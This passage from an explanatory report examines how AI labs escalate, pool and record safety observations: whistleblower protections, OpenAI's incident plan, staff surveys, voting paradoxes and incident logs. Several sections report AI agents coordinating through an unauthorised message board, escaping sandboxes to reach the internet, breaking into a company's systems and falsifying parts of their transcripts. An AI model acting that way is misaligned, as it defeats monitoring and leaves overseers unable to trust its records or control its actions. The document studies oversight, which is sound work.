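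Protection from punishment is separate from access to the channel. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), explains that to be protected, employees need reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation. They may take it to the attorney general, federal authorities, someone at the company with authority over them, or an authorised investigator. Employers must also give staff written notice of these rights every year and have them acknowledge it.

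Protection for people who report inside the company is valuable because other American laws don't always provide it. AIWI notes that the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect people who reported only internally and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also warns that a company's own promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable, because standard American employment contracts let management dismiss people at will.

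AIWI cites SEC data in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, but 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These figures help explain why the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid company channels. They don't measure how risky internal reporting is, because they describe different groups of people and because employers can't easily punish somebody for a report they haven't heard about. If employees follow the center's advice, a regulator may learn of a danger before the colleagues who could stop it do.

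Talking to an outside expert is riskier still. OpenAI's policy protects reports to regulators, police and legislators, and in Europe it recognises limited rights to go public, but it lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. A safety researcher who wants an outsider's opinion on a strange result therefore has to get the company's permission first or leave out anything confidential.

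Evidence from other industries supports some of what California has done. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. They conclude that government programmes would work better if they protected whistleblowers, let them report anonymously and paid them. The cases involve people who came forward, so they can't be used to estimate how many others kept quiet. Payment also makes more sense for reports of wrongdoing than for reports of puzzling model behaviour, because a lab that paid for every strange transcript would receive a great many of them.

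### OpenAI's plan for escalation

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to leave less of this to individual judgement. Its August 2026 plan adds a protocol for misbehaving models to the company's existing incident response plan, with four parts:

- Severity triggers specify which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company will respond at each level of severity. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls.
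- An escalation procedure covers what employees notice as well as what automated monitors detect.
- Response ownership specifies which teams must take part in an incident, so that alignment researchers don't depend on security engineers to think of inviting them.
- Decision rights settle who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart.

These would have applied to the events before the breach. In May, the message board would have triggered an escalation as unauthorised coordination, even if the team thought it was harmless. On 7 July, one identifiable person or group would have had to approve the restart. OpenAI would still have needed to make sure that person or group had heard about what happened in May and June.

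The plan's strictest rules cover automated alerts. When a monitor detects something worrying in a model's reasoning or actions, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a pause should come at most about an hour after detection. This rule makes pausing the default, and under it the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a good reason to let the run continue.

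The rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. One person might have dismissed the 27 June alert because the test was meant to involve hacking, while another might have taken it seriously because the agents were using the software store to get into the network. Making coordination between agents a clear trigger would settle whether such an alert is a false alarm, as long as responders knew about the trigger and applied it.

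OpenAI's plan was only partly in force when the company published it. OpenAI described the monitors, the pages and the expectation of a pause as existing practice, though it was still extending the monitors to all work in which models use tools. It described the triggers, ownership and decision rights mostly as future work, and gave no completion date. It was also building tools to shut down evaluations across the company, and to stop one automatically if nobody answered a page.

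Employees' own observations had no comparable deadline. OpenAI promised only to sort and escalate them "appropriately", which leaves an employee unsure when to expect an answer. A monitor may catch most agents that reach the internet, but it won't pick up an employee's sense that a model's explanations have become a little too smooth. Promising to answer such a report within two working days would take a lab little effort.

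### Internal audit

Most of these channels depend on someone deciding to use them, but internal audit does not. In a typical large company, internal auditors check whether the company's controls work. They report to a committee of the board, so the managers whose work they check can't easily stop them from delivering bad news.

Auditors at a lab could pick 20 alerts from the past quarter and trace each one to find out who saw it, whom they told and who made the decision. If they had picked the alert of 27 June, they might have discovered before anyone complained that responders knew about the message board but leaders didn't. They could also interview people who had never filed a report and ask what they had noticed.

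Few AI companies promise anything like this in their safety frameworks. Seven of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including OpenAI, scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft did best with 50%, while Anthropic got 25% and Google DeepMind 10%. A company may have auditors it doesn't mention in its framework, but they may work on accounts and legal compliance. Stelling and colleagues also distinguish between checking that staff followed a policy and checking that the policy controls the risk. An auditor who only confirmed that responders had closed every June alert on time would have missed the problem.

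Auditors who work on AI safety would therefore need to understand transcripts, or borrow staff who do. The people who understand a model best often helped to build it, so they may be reviewing their own work. A lab could reduce this problem by using experts from a different project and letting the auditors write the conclusions.

Drills could also test the system. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA the highest score for escalation, 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. A lab could tell staff that their normal work will sometimes include invented transcripts, then give an evaluator a realistic one of an agent escaping. The auditors could then time how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the run.

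## Pooling: combining separate observations into one judgement

Even if every report reaches someone who can act on it, that person still has to work out what to conclude from all of them together. Pooling means combining several people's observations or judgements into one estimate or decision. It can go wrong even when everyone is honest and every report is accurate.

### What several reports are worth together

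Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, and its simplest form uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An observation's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observation is if the suspected fault exists than if it doesn't. Suppose a lab's leaders think there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a new model has a serious fault, such as a tendency to get around its sandbox. An engineer then sees unusual network traffic of a kind that occurs with half of the models that have the fault and a tenth of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise fivefold to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%.

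An evaluator and a product tester each report a different observation that is also five times as likely if the fault exists. If the three observations are independent, the odds become 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 to 99, or 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%.

Independence here means that, once you know whether the fault exists, knowing one observation doesn't help you predict the others. If all three people read the same log, their reports count as one observation, and the probability stays near 5% however many of them report the fault.

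| What the lab has | Odds | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Three reports based on the same log | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Two reports based on one log, and one independent report | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| Three independent reports | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| Three independent reports, and seven teams that looked just as carefully and saw nothing | 2 to 99 | 2% |

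The last row matters because reporting channels collect sightings but rarely receive reports from people who looked and found nothing. In this example, a team that looks has a 50% chance of seeing nothing if the fault exists and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Each empty search therefore multiplies the odds that the fault exists by 5/9, and seven of them almost cancel the three reports.

Whoever pools reports therefore needs to trace their sources by asking each person which transcripts or logs they read, what they saw themselves and what they heard from a colleague, and by finding out who else looked. Anonymous reports make this harder because two of them may come from the same person, though a channel that lets the recipient write back reduces the problem. Reports based on different logs can also share a cause. For example, one misconfigured job could produce both the engineer's odd traffic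 and the evaluator's strange transcript.

Nobody at a lab knows these ratios precisely, and the answer depends heavily on them. With ratios of 2 instead of 5, three independent reports bring the probability to only 7%, and with ratios of 10 they bring it to 91%. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to ask than for producing a number. For the Hugging Face breach, it suggests that OpenAI should have treated its sightings of the message board in May and June 2026 as almost independent evidence, since they came from different runs about a month apart. If two teams had looked at the same run, the second sighting would have added little.

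### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

The obvious way to combine observations is to have the people who made them meet and discuss them. Psychologists have studied such discussions using a task called a hidden profile, in which the group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold.

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the original experiment in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every member had read everything about all three, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and which two varied between members. The members of each group still had the full description of A between them, so A's superiority was what logicians call distributed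 knowledge. However, only about 18% of these groups chose A.

A launch meeting can easily have the same structure. Everyone knows the benchmark scores and the release date, which favour going ahead. The reasons for delay may be a tool crash that only one evaluator knows about, a strange login that only one engineer saw, and one tester's unease.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of their members' unique information made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups talked face to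 face or through computers, so moving a lab's meetings to Slack is unlikely to solve the problem.

Chance explains much of this. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. With ten people, the chance for a fact they all know rises to 97%, while the chance for a fact only one knows stays at 30%. Inviting more people to a safety meeting brings in more unique facts, but each of them then competes with more facts for the group's attention.

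People also usually enter a discussion with a preference based on what they already know, and then notice and repeat facts that support it. When someone mentions a fact that others recognise, the others can confirm it, and experiments by Gwen Wittenbaum and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listeners then see one another as more competent. Nobody else can confirm a fact that only one engineer knows, so that engineer may have to defend it alone.

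Several remedies have some experimental support. Stasser and colleagues found that groups did better when everyone knew which members had special information about which topics. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start solved more hidden profiles than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody initially favoured the right answer. Disagreement gave them a reason to keep looking at the evidence. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth suggest that asking someone to play devil's advocate is less effective than real disagreement, possibly because the others know the person doesn't mean it.

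These findings are easy for a chair to apply. Before a restart or a launch, each participant could write down what they know that others in the room probably don't, and the chair could read out these notes before anyone says which decision they prefer. Asking "Does anyone object?" is a poor way to find information that only one person has, because that person may not realise it is grounds for an objection until it is combined with what someone else knows.

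The experiments exaggerate the danger because researchers design hidden profiles so that the information everyone has favors the wrong conclusion. In most real meetings it probably favors the right one, and a group that relies on it will usually decide correctly. Most of the participants were also students with little at stake. But a lab can't tell beforehand which of its meetings have a hidden profile, and checking takes perhaps ten minutes.

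### When majority votes contradict each other

A committee that has heard all the evidence may still disagree about it and take a vote. Suppose a lab's policy is to pause work on a model if two things are true: the model is able to get out of its sandbox, and it would try to do so without being asked. Three people vote:

| | Able to get out | Would try unprompted | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
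| Alignment lead | Yes | No | No |
| Product lead | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee accepts each condition for a pause by two votes to one, yet rejects the pause by the same margin, even though each member's views are consistent. If it votes only on whether to pause, the minutes will show that most members saw no need for one, but not that each alarming claim had majority support.

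Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered groups that judge at least two separate claims and a third that connects them, such as "both are true". No rule for turning the members' judgements into the group's can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
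- It gives every member equal weight.
- It handles every claim in the same way, so that the group's judgement on a claim depends only on what members think about that claim.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. If it votes only on the two conditions and derives the conclusion from the results, it no longer treats every claim the same way. If it lets one officer decide after hearing the others, members no longer have equal weight. Discussion may also bring members' views close enough together that the contradiction doesn't arise, though no rule can guarantee that.

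Whether a safety committee votes on the conditions or on the conclusion affects how often it catches a real danger. Suppose each of the three members has an 80% chance of being right about each condition, and their errors are independent. If the model meets both conditions, the committee will pause about 80% of the time if it votes on the conditions, and about 70% if it votes directly on the pause. If the model meets only one condition, the committee will pause unnecessarily about 9% of the time if it votes on the conditions, and about 7% if it votes directly on the pause. A lab that considers a missed danger much worse than an unnecessary pause should therefore vote on the conditions.

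The committee should choose its procedure before it knows how the votes will fall, because otherwise members can pick the one that gives the result they want. Whoever writes the list of conditions can also influence the result. Adding a third condition, such as that an escape would cause serious harm, makes a pause harder to reach even if nobody's opinion of the model has changed. Recording the vote on every condition at least lets someone see later which belief the decision depended on.

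List and Pettit's theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements. If members give probabilities instead, the committee can average them without contradicting itself. But the average can understate the combined evidence. When three people with separate evidence each say 5%, their average is 5%, although by Bayes' rule their combined evidence may justify 56%.

### Methods of pooling and the evidence for them

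The main methods differ in whether people hear one another before they answer, and in whether they give reasons or only a verdict.

| Method | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee discussion | People meet, argue and settle on an answer. | Problems where one person can show the others why an answer is right | Unique information may never come up. |
| Independent written estimates | Each person writes a number before hearing anyone else's, and someone takes the middle value or average. | People who have the same evidence but judge it differently | The result can understate separate pieces of evidence that agree. |
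| Delphi rounds | Experts give anonymous estimates and reasons, see a summary and revise. | Experts who might defer to a senior colleague | It is slow, and agreement can pass for accuracy. |
| Structured interviews | An interviewer asks people prepared questions one at a time. | Observations nobody has put into words | It takes a lot of skilled time. |
| Prediction markets | Employees bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. | Questions with a clear answer fairly soon | The price doesn't explain itself. |
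| Staff surveys | Many people answer the same short questions. | Opinions about a model that many staff have used | Wording and follow-up can steer the result. |

Committees can be excellent at reasoning, even though they do poorly in the hidden-profile studies. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle in which they chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the students working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Someone who makes a correct argument can persuade the others. A committee is therefore a good place to find out whether a test result really supports a conclusion, provided that its members have already shared the relevant facts.

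Combining independent estimates works because people's errors partly cancel out, but discussing the question first can weaken this effect. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let some of them see others' answers between rounds. Those students gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group. A lab can avoid this problem by collecting everyone's estimate before the meeting. It should also ask for the evidence behind each estimate, so that someone can check whether three estimates of 5% should be averaged or combined into a much higher figure.

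The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the effects of status. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after several rounds they differed by roughly a factor of two. The estimates were never tested. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed studies that used questions with known answers. They found that Delphi groups did better than simple averages in 12 studies and worse in 2, and better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 and worse in 1, with a few ties. Many of those studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results are encouraging but not strong evidence about specialists assessing a new model.

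Delphi would suit a question such as how likely a model would be to exceed a cyber threshold if testers had another month. It would have been far too slow for the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff had to decide what to do about a run in progress.

Interviews are better for finding out what people saw than for predicting anything. The closest research is on eyewitnesses to crimes. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer asks witnesses to imagine themselves back at the scene, to report everything, even if it seems trivial, and to recount the events in a different order. A 1999 meta-analysis by Günter Köhnken and colleagues, covering 55 comparisons with ordinary interviews, found that cognitive interviews produced many more correct details and somewhat more errors. The share of details that were correct was about the same (85% against 82% in ordinary interviews). An interviewer might have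 learned more by asking the uneasy GPT-4o testers to reopen the conversations that had bothered them and point to the sentences than by asking for a rating on a form.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company ran for their own employees. They report that the markets beat the companies' expert forecasts, cutting the average squared error by up to 25%, despite having few traders and small prizes. Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, though the bias shrank as traders gained experience.

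An earlier study of Google's markets, by the same two economists and Justin Wolfers, found that newly hired employees tended to be optimistic and that the bias grew on days when Google's share price was rising. It also found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to make similar trades. Like people reading the same log in the earlier example, they were relying on shared information. A price based on 50 traders from one floor may therefore contain much less information than one based on 50 independent traders.

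Prediction markets would have further problems at AI labs. Employees can bet on whether a model will pass a threshold by 1 March, but not easily on whether releasing it would cause a disaster, because a high price may stop the release and leave the bet unsettled. Anyone who could profit from an incident would also have an incentive to cause or allow it, even if the prize were small. Still, a price of 30% on "an agent will reach the internet from a sandbox this quarter" would have been useful to OpenAI's leaders in June 2026, provided that someone then asked the buyers why they had bought.

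### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has, unusually, used its employees' opinions as a main piece of evidence on whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. It already listed an "internal model use survey" among its evaluations when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By February 2026 the survey had become much more important because the automated tests were no longer hard enough.

A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model beat most of the tests meant to rule this out. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speed-up, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental set-up. On another set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would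 have ruled out the capability, and the model scored 0.61.

Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its technical staff whether they thought it more than 50% likely that three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic also acknowledged the risk that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

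Eleven of the 16 considered a replacement unlikely, three considered it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Some of their other answers seemed to conflict with these. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either answered an easier or different question or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

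The respondents also said the model had trouble revising a plan in light of new information, missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover, and lost track of context in large codebases. These comments are arguably more informative than the vote, since another employee could check them. The respondents' estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate and only one said 700%, the mean without that person would have been about 115%, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

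The survey was advisory. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the determination. They had no preset number of answers that would settle the matter, although Anthropic says it would expect many staff across most of its research areas to say yes if a model had crossed the threshold. It's unclear what the company would have concluded if the five had stood by their answers.

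Anthropic called the judgement more tenuous than for any previous model and said it was unclear how close the model was to the threshold. As a precaution, it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, the kind of analysis Anthropic's policy would have required if the model had been above the threshold.

#### What critics made of the survey

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of an employee survey, though he thought every other company's system was worse. Outside reviewers at METR, who had access to the questions, gave the most detailed criticism. Their *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

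METR's most serious objection is that the most reassuring answer a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have come out as 0 of 16 whether all 16 had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, yet those two estimates should lead to very different decisions. METR suggests adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)", or letting people write any percentage.

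Anthropic asked the five people whose answers implied more risk to clarify them but, as far as its account shows, did not ask the 11 whose answers implied less, some of whom may also have misread the question. Following up with only the five could lower the number of alarming answers but not raise it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it notes that people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a direct conversation than in a survey.

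It also turned out that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic referred to the safety level being assessed in the survey's title, and told staff in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. In the key table, it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers both the wording and the small sample minor problems. The 16 participants were not picked at random, and five initially said yes. Even if they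 had been picked at random and none had said yes, up to about 17% of Anthropic's technical staff could plausibly have said yes if asked.

METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its early 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed. Surveying more people would not correct an error that most of them share.

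Despite these criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from the model automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed without that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, so it is somewhat reassuring that the published criticism is blunt.

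#### Later models and other labs

Anthropic has since changed both the question and how it answers it. Under the newer version of its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no staff survey on this question. The most important factor in the company's judgement was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

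This is still a pooled judgement by employees, but the card doesn't say whose experience counted, how the company collected it or whether anyone disagreed. Outsiders could identify the serious flaws in the February survey because Anthropic had published the sample, the question and the answers. They can't examine a general impression this way.

Other evidence partly makes up for this. Anthropic tracks how much staff use its models and how much of its research output involves AI assistance, and combines these figures with direct estimates of productivity. It argues that staff would have taken up Opus 5 more than they had if it were a big practical advance on the previous best model. Employees' choices of model are less affected by how a question is worded, and don't depend on their ability to measure their own speed. But uptake can lag behind capability while people learn to use a new model,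 and Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. It reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November review of the system card for Anthropic's next release, criticises how the company makes this judgement in a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

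Anthropic appears to be the only leading lab to have published a staff survey as evidence about a capability threshold. The closest practice OpenAI has described is hands-on testing before a launch. It promised to give this testing more weight after the GPT-4o update, but it has not explained how it combines the testers' impressions.

A lab could also improve on Anthropic's survey by asking staff what they have already seen. They are much better placed to answer that than to say whether a model could replace a colleague within three months, which is a forecast about future tools, and they have little practice at making such forecasts. A short monthly survey could ask everyone who works with unreleased models whether they have seen one get around a restriction, and where. At OpenAI, such a survey in early June 2026 would have reached the team that had seen an agent using the message board,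 even if no one on the team thought the sighting was worth reporting.

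## Shared records: logs, risk reports and who may read them

If OpenAI had run such a survey in early June, the staff who handled the alert of 27 June would still have needed to find, within minutes, what another team had written weeks earlier. They could have done that with a shared record, a lasting document or database that people other than the author can consult. An employee who only tells a manager about a strange transcript depends on that manager's memory. A written entry remains after both have left, and people who knew neither of them can search for it. Someone who reads it alongside another entry may also notice a connection that neither author could have seen.

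### From raw logs to published reports

Labs keep several kinds of record, which differ in how far they are from what somebody saw:

| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs | Software, automatically | Staff with access, and increasingly AI models | Whatever the software doesn't capture |
| Incident database | Whoever noticed or handled an event | Responders and safety staff | Events that nobody thought worth an entry, and most details of the rest |
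| Risk register, a list of things that could go wrong | Managers and risk specialists | Managers and auditors | The individual events behind each risk |
| Safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe | Safety teams | People deciding whether to go ahead | Observations that don't fit the argument |
| System card | Staff preparing a launch | Customers, researchers and the public | Secrets, and models that the lab never launches |
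| Periodic risk report | Safety specialists, with executives' approval | Directors, regulators, staff and the public, often in different versions | Most of what happened between reports |

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied after the Hugging Face breach lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Labs also have to decide how long to keep transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into a real company's systems in April, which was possible only because it still had the April transcripts.

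An incident database contains only what people choose to enter. The best-known public one, the AI Incident Database, depends on contributors who submit news reports and volunteer editors who group them by incident. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 incidents there, based on 4,406 media reports. Journalists rarely hear about a strange transcript that harmed nobody, so a lab can't rely on a public database to collect its near misses.

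A risk register might list the risk that an agent reaches the internet from its sandbox, with an estimate of how likely this is and the name of someone responsible for preventing it. If the incident database then receives three reports of escapes, that person should revise the estimate, so somebody has to compare the two records. A register covers only risks that people have thought of, and most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown ones.

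Safety cases can help with this because staff can learn from them which observations would matter. In a safety case, a lab usually argues that a model can't cause a certain harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Suppose the argument depends on agents in separate runs being unable to communicate. Any employee who has read it and then sees those agents leaving each other notes will know that the argument has failed, even if the notes look harmless. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Giving that list of conditions to everyone who works with the model would take very little effort.

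When a template includes a risk section, people may leave it blank or copy text from elsewhere. Rao and colleagues examined about 461,000 model cards, documents that developers attach to models they share on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section related to risk, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Most were the blank template. Many of these developers have far fewer resources than a frontier lab, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of system cards. But a lab that adds a required field to its incident form should expect some employees to fill it with whatever is quickest to write.

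### Two entries that belong together

Suppose that two teams at an invented lab each file an incident on the same day:

| | Security team's entry | Evaluation team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Account access | Test quality |
| Description | "A service account logged in from an unexpected machine. We changed the password." | "The agent finished a six-hour task in 40 minutes. We discarded the score." |
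| Suspected cause | An engineer's script | A faulty timer |

Both teams dealt sensibly with the problem in front of them. The entries have different categories and no important words in common, so someone who searches for suspicious logins will never find the discarded score. The lab could make them easier to connect by adding the same few fields to every entry:

| Shared field | Security team's entry | Evaluation team's entry |
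|---|---|---|
| Machine | Node 88 | Node 88 |
| Date | 4 March | 4 March |
| Model and run | Unknown | Model M7, run 4417 |
| Has anyone confirmed the cause? | No | No |
| Person to ask | Priya | Tom |

A search for entries about the same machine on the same day now returns both. Someone reading them together might suspect that the agent found the account's password and used it to get extra computing power. They could then check the transcript of run 4417. There may still be an innocent explanation, but the two teams' guesses no longer look sufficient.

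Some fields in a log entry are much more useful than others for finding related entries. If the lab files 300 entries in a 30-day month, there are 44,850 possible pairs. If the entries are spread evenly across five models, about 9,000 pairs would involve the same model, far too many to investigate. If they are spread evenly across 1,000 machines, only about 45 pairs would share a machine by chance, and only one or two would share both a machine and a date. A lab should therefore record specifics such as machines, accounts and software packages, as well as the broad category. The system could also show each author any earlier entries with matching details, so that finding a connection doesn't depend on someone deciding to search.

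The field for an unconfirmed cause keeps a guess from being accepted as fact. Without it, a busy reader would probably assume that an investigation had identified "a faulty timer" as the cause.

Categories can separate related entries at real labs too. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that breaks into a server could reasonably come under either. OpenAI has not said publicly whether staff can search the records of both plans at once. It commits to a retrospective after an incident only "if needed", so the original entry may be the only record of an event that seemed minor. This makes the fields in that entry more important.

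### What OpenAI and Anthropic show their staff

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff put test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. OpenAI promises to keep records of the relevant reports to the group and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, but the company can withhold highly sensitive information.

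This right helps employees correct mistakes in what decision-makers have heard. An evaluator who knows that 14 runs were cut short could ask for the summary and discover that it doesn't mention them. But the framework sets no deadline for the summary, and one that arrives after the launch is much less useful. Employees also have to know that a summary exists before they can ask for it. A lab could avoid both problems by automatically sending the draft to everyone whose tests it describes. OpenAI may change these rules, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

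Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff a larger part in producing the record. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists write a draft, and colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must then share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

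Passing on the feedback may be the most useful part of this process. Unlike the NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch, a director at Anthropic should at least be able to see an objection that executives have overruled. But directors and trustees normally see the feedback only after the executives have approved the report. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

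In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also reconsider whether its decisions since the previous report to use certain high-risk models internally still seem reasonable, given what it has learned. This gives someone a reason to reread old evidence alongside the new. Anthropic says it will try to minimise redactions in both the public version and the version for employees with regular clearance.

If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days rather than wait six months. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when an employee first sees a warning sign, so they never start if three teams each hold part of the evidence and nobody combines it. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they rely largely on what the company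 says about itself.

### Reports on models used inside the lab

A lab's staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders learn it exists. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) analyses what the law requires during this period and proposes a standard for reporting on it.

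California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on developers' internal use of their own models. A developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither act sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

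European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly cover a company's internal use of its own model, but the accompanying Code of Practice counts it as use. Companies that sign the code must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

Delaney and colleagues want each company to write a safety case covering both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee or contractor who misuses one. For each danger, the company would discuss means, motive and opportunity. It might argue, for example, that a model lacks the skill to steal its own weights, has behaved well when it appeared to be unobserved, and has no access to where the weights are stored. The argument about skill is the most likely to fail as models improve, so a company shouldn't depend on it alone.

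If a more capable model or a serious, unforeseen incident undermined the safety case, the company would have to update the regulator within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months, partly because many small changes can add up to a large increase in risk. The reports would include the strongest arguments against the company's conclusion and explain why any recommended evidence was missing.

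For OpenAI, a 14-day deadline counted from the first internet access on 26 May would have fallen on 9 June, more than two weeks before the ExploitGym alert and four weeks before the company restarted its evaluations. To meet that deadline, someone would have had to ask what agents were doing with the software store. But the deadline would have applied only if the team that saw the behaviour, or someone it told, had recognised it as serious. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by recommending a low threshold for listing misbehaviour in the reports, so that they include possible warning signs as well as confirmed problems. A sighting that didn't trigger an urgent update could still appear in the next quarterly report, though that might have been too late for the Hugging Face breach.

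Whoever writes a risk report has to collect evidence from evaluators, security engineers and people who use the model every day. Collecting that evidence might be worthwhile even if the regulator did a poor job of reading the report. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports cannot replace technical safeguards, and that their value depends on whether regulators can assess them.

### Using AI to read the records

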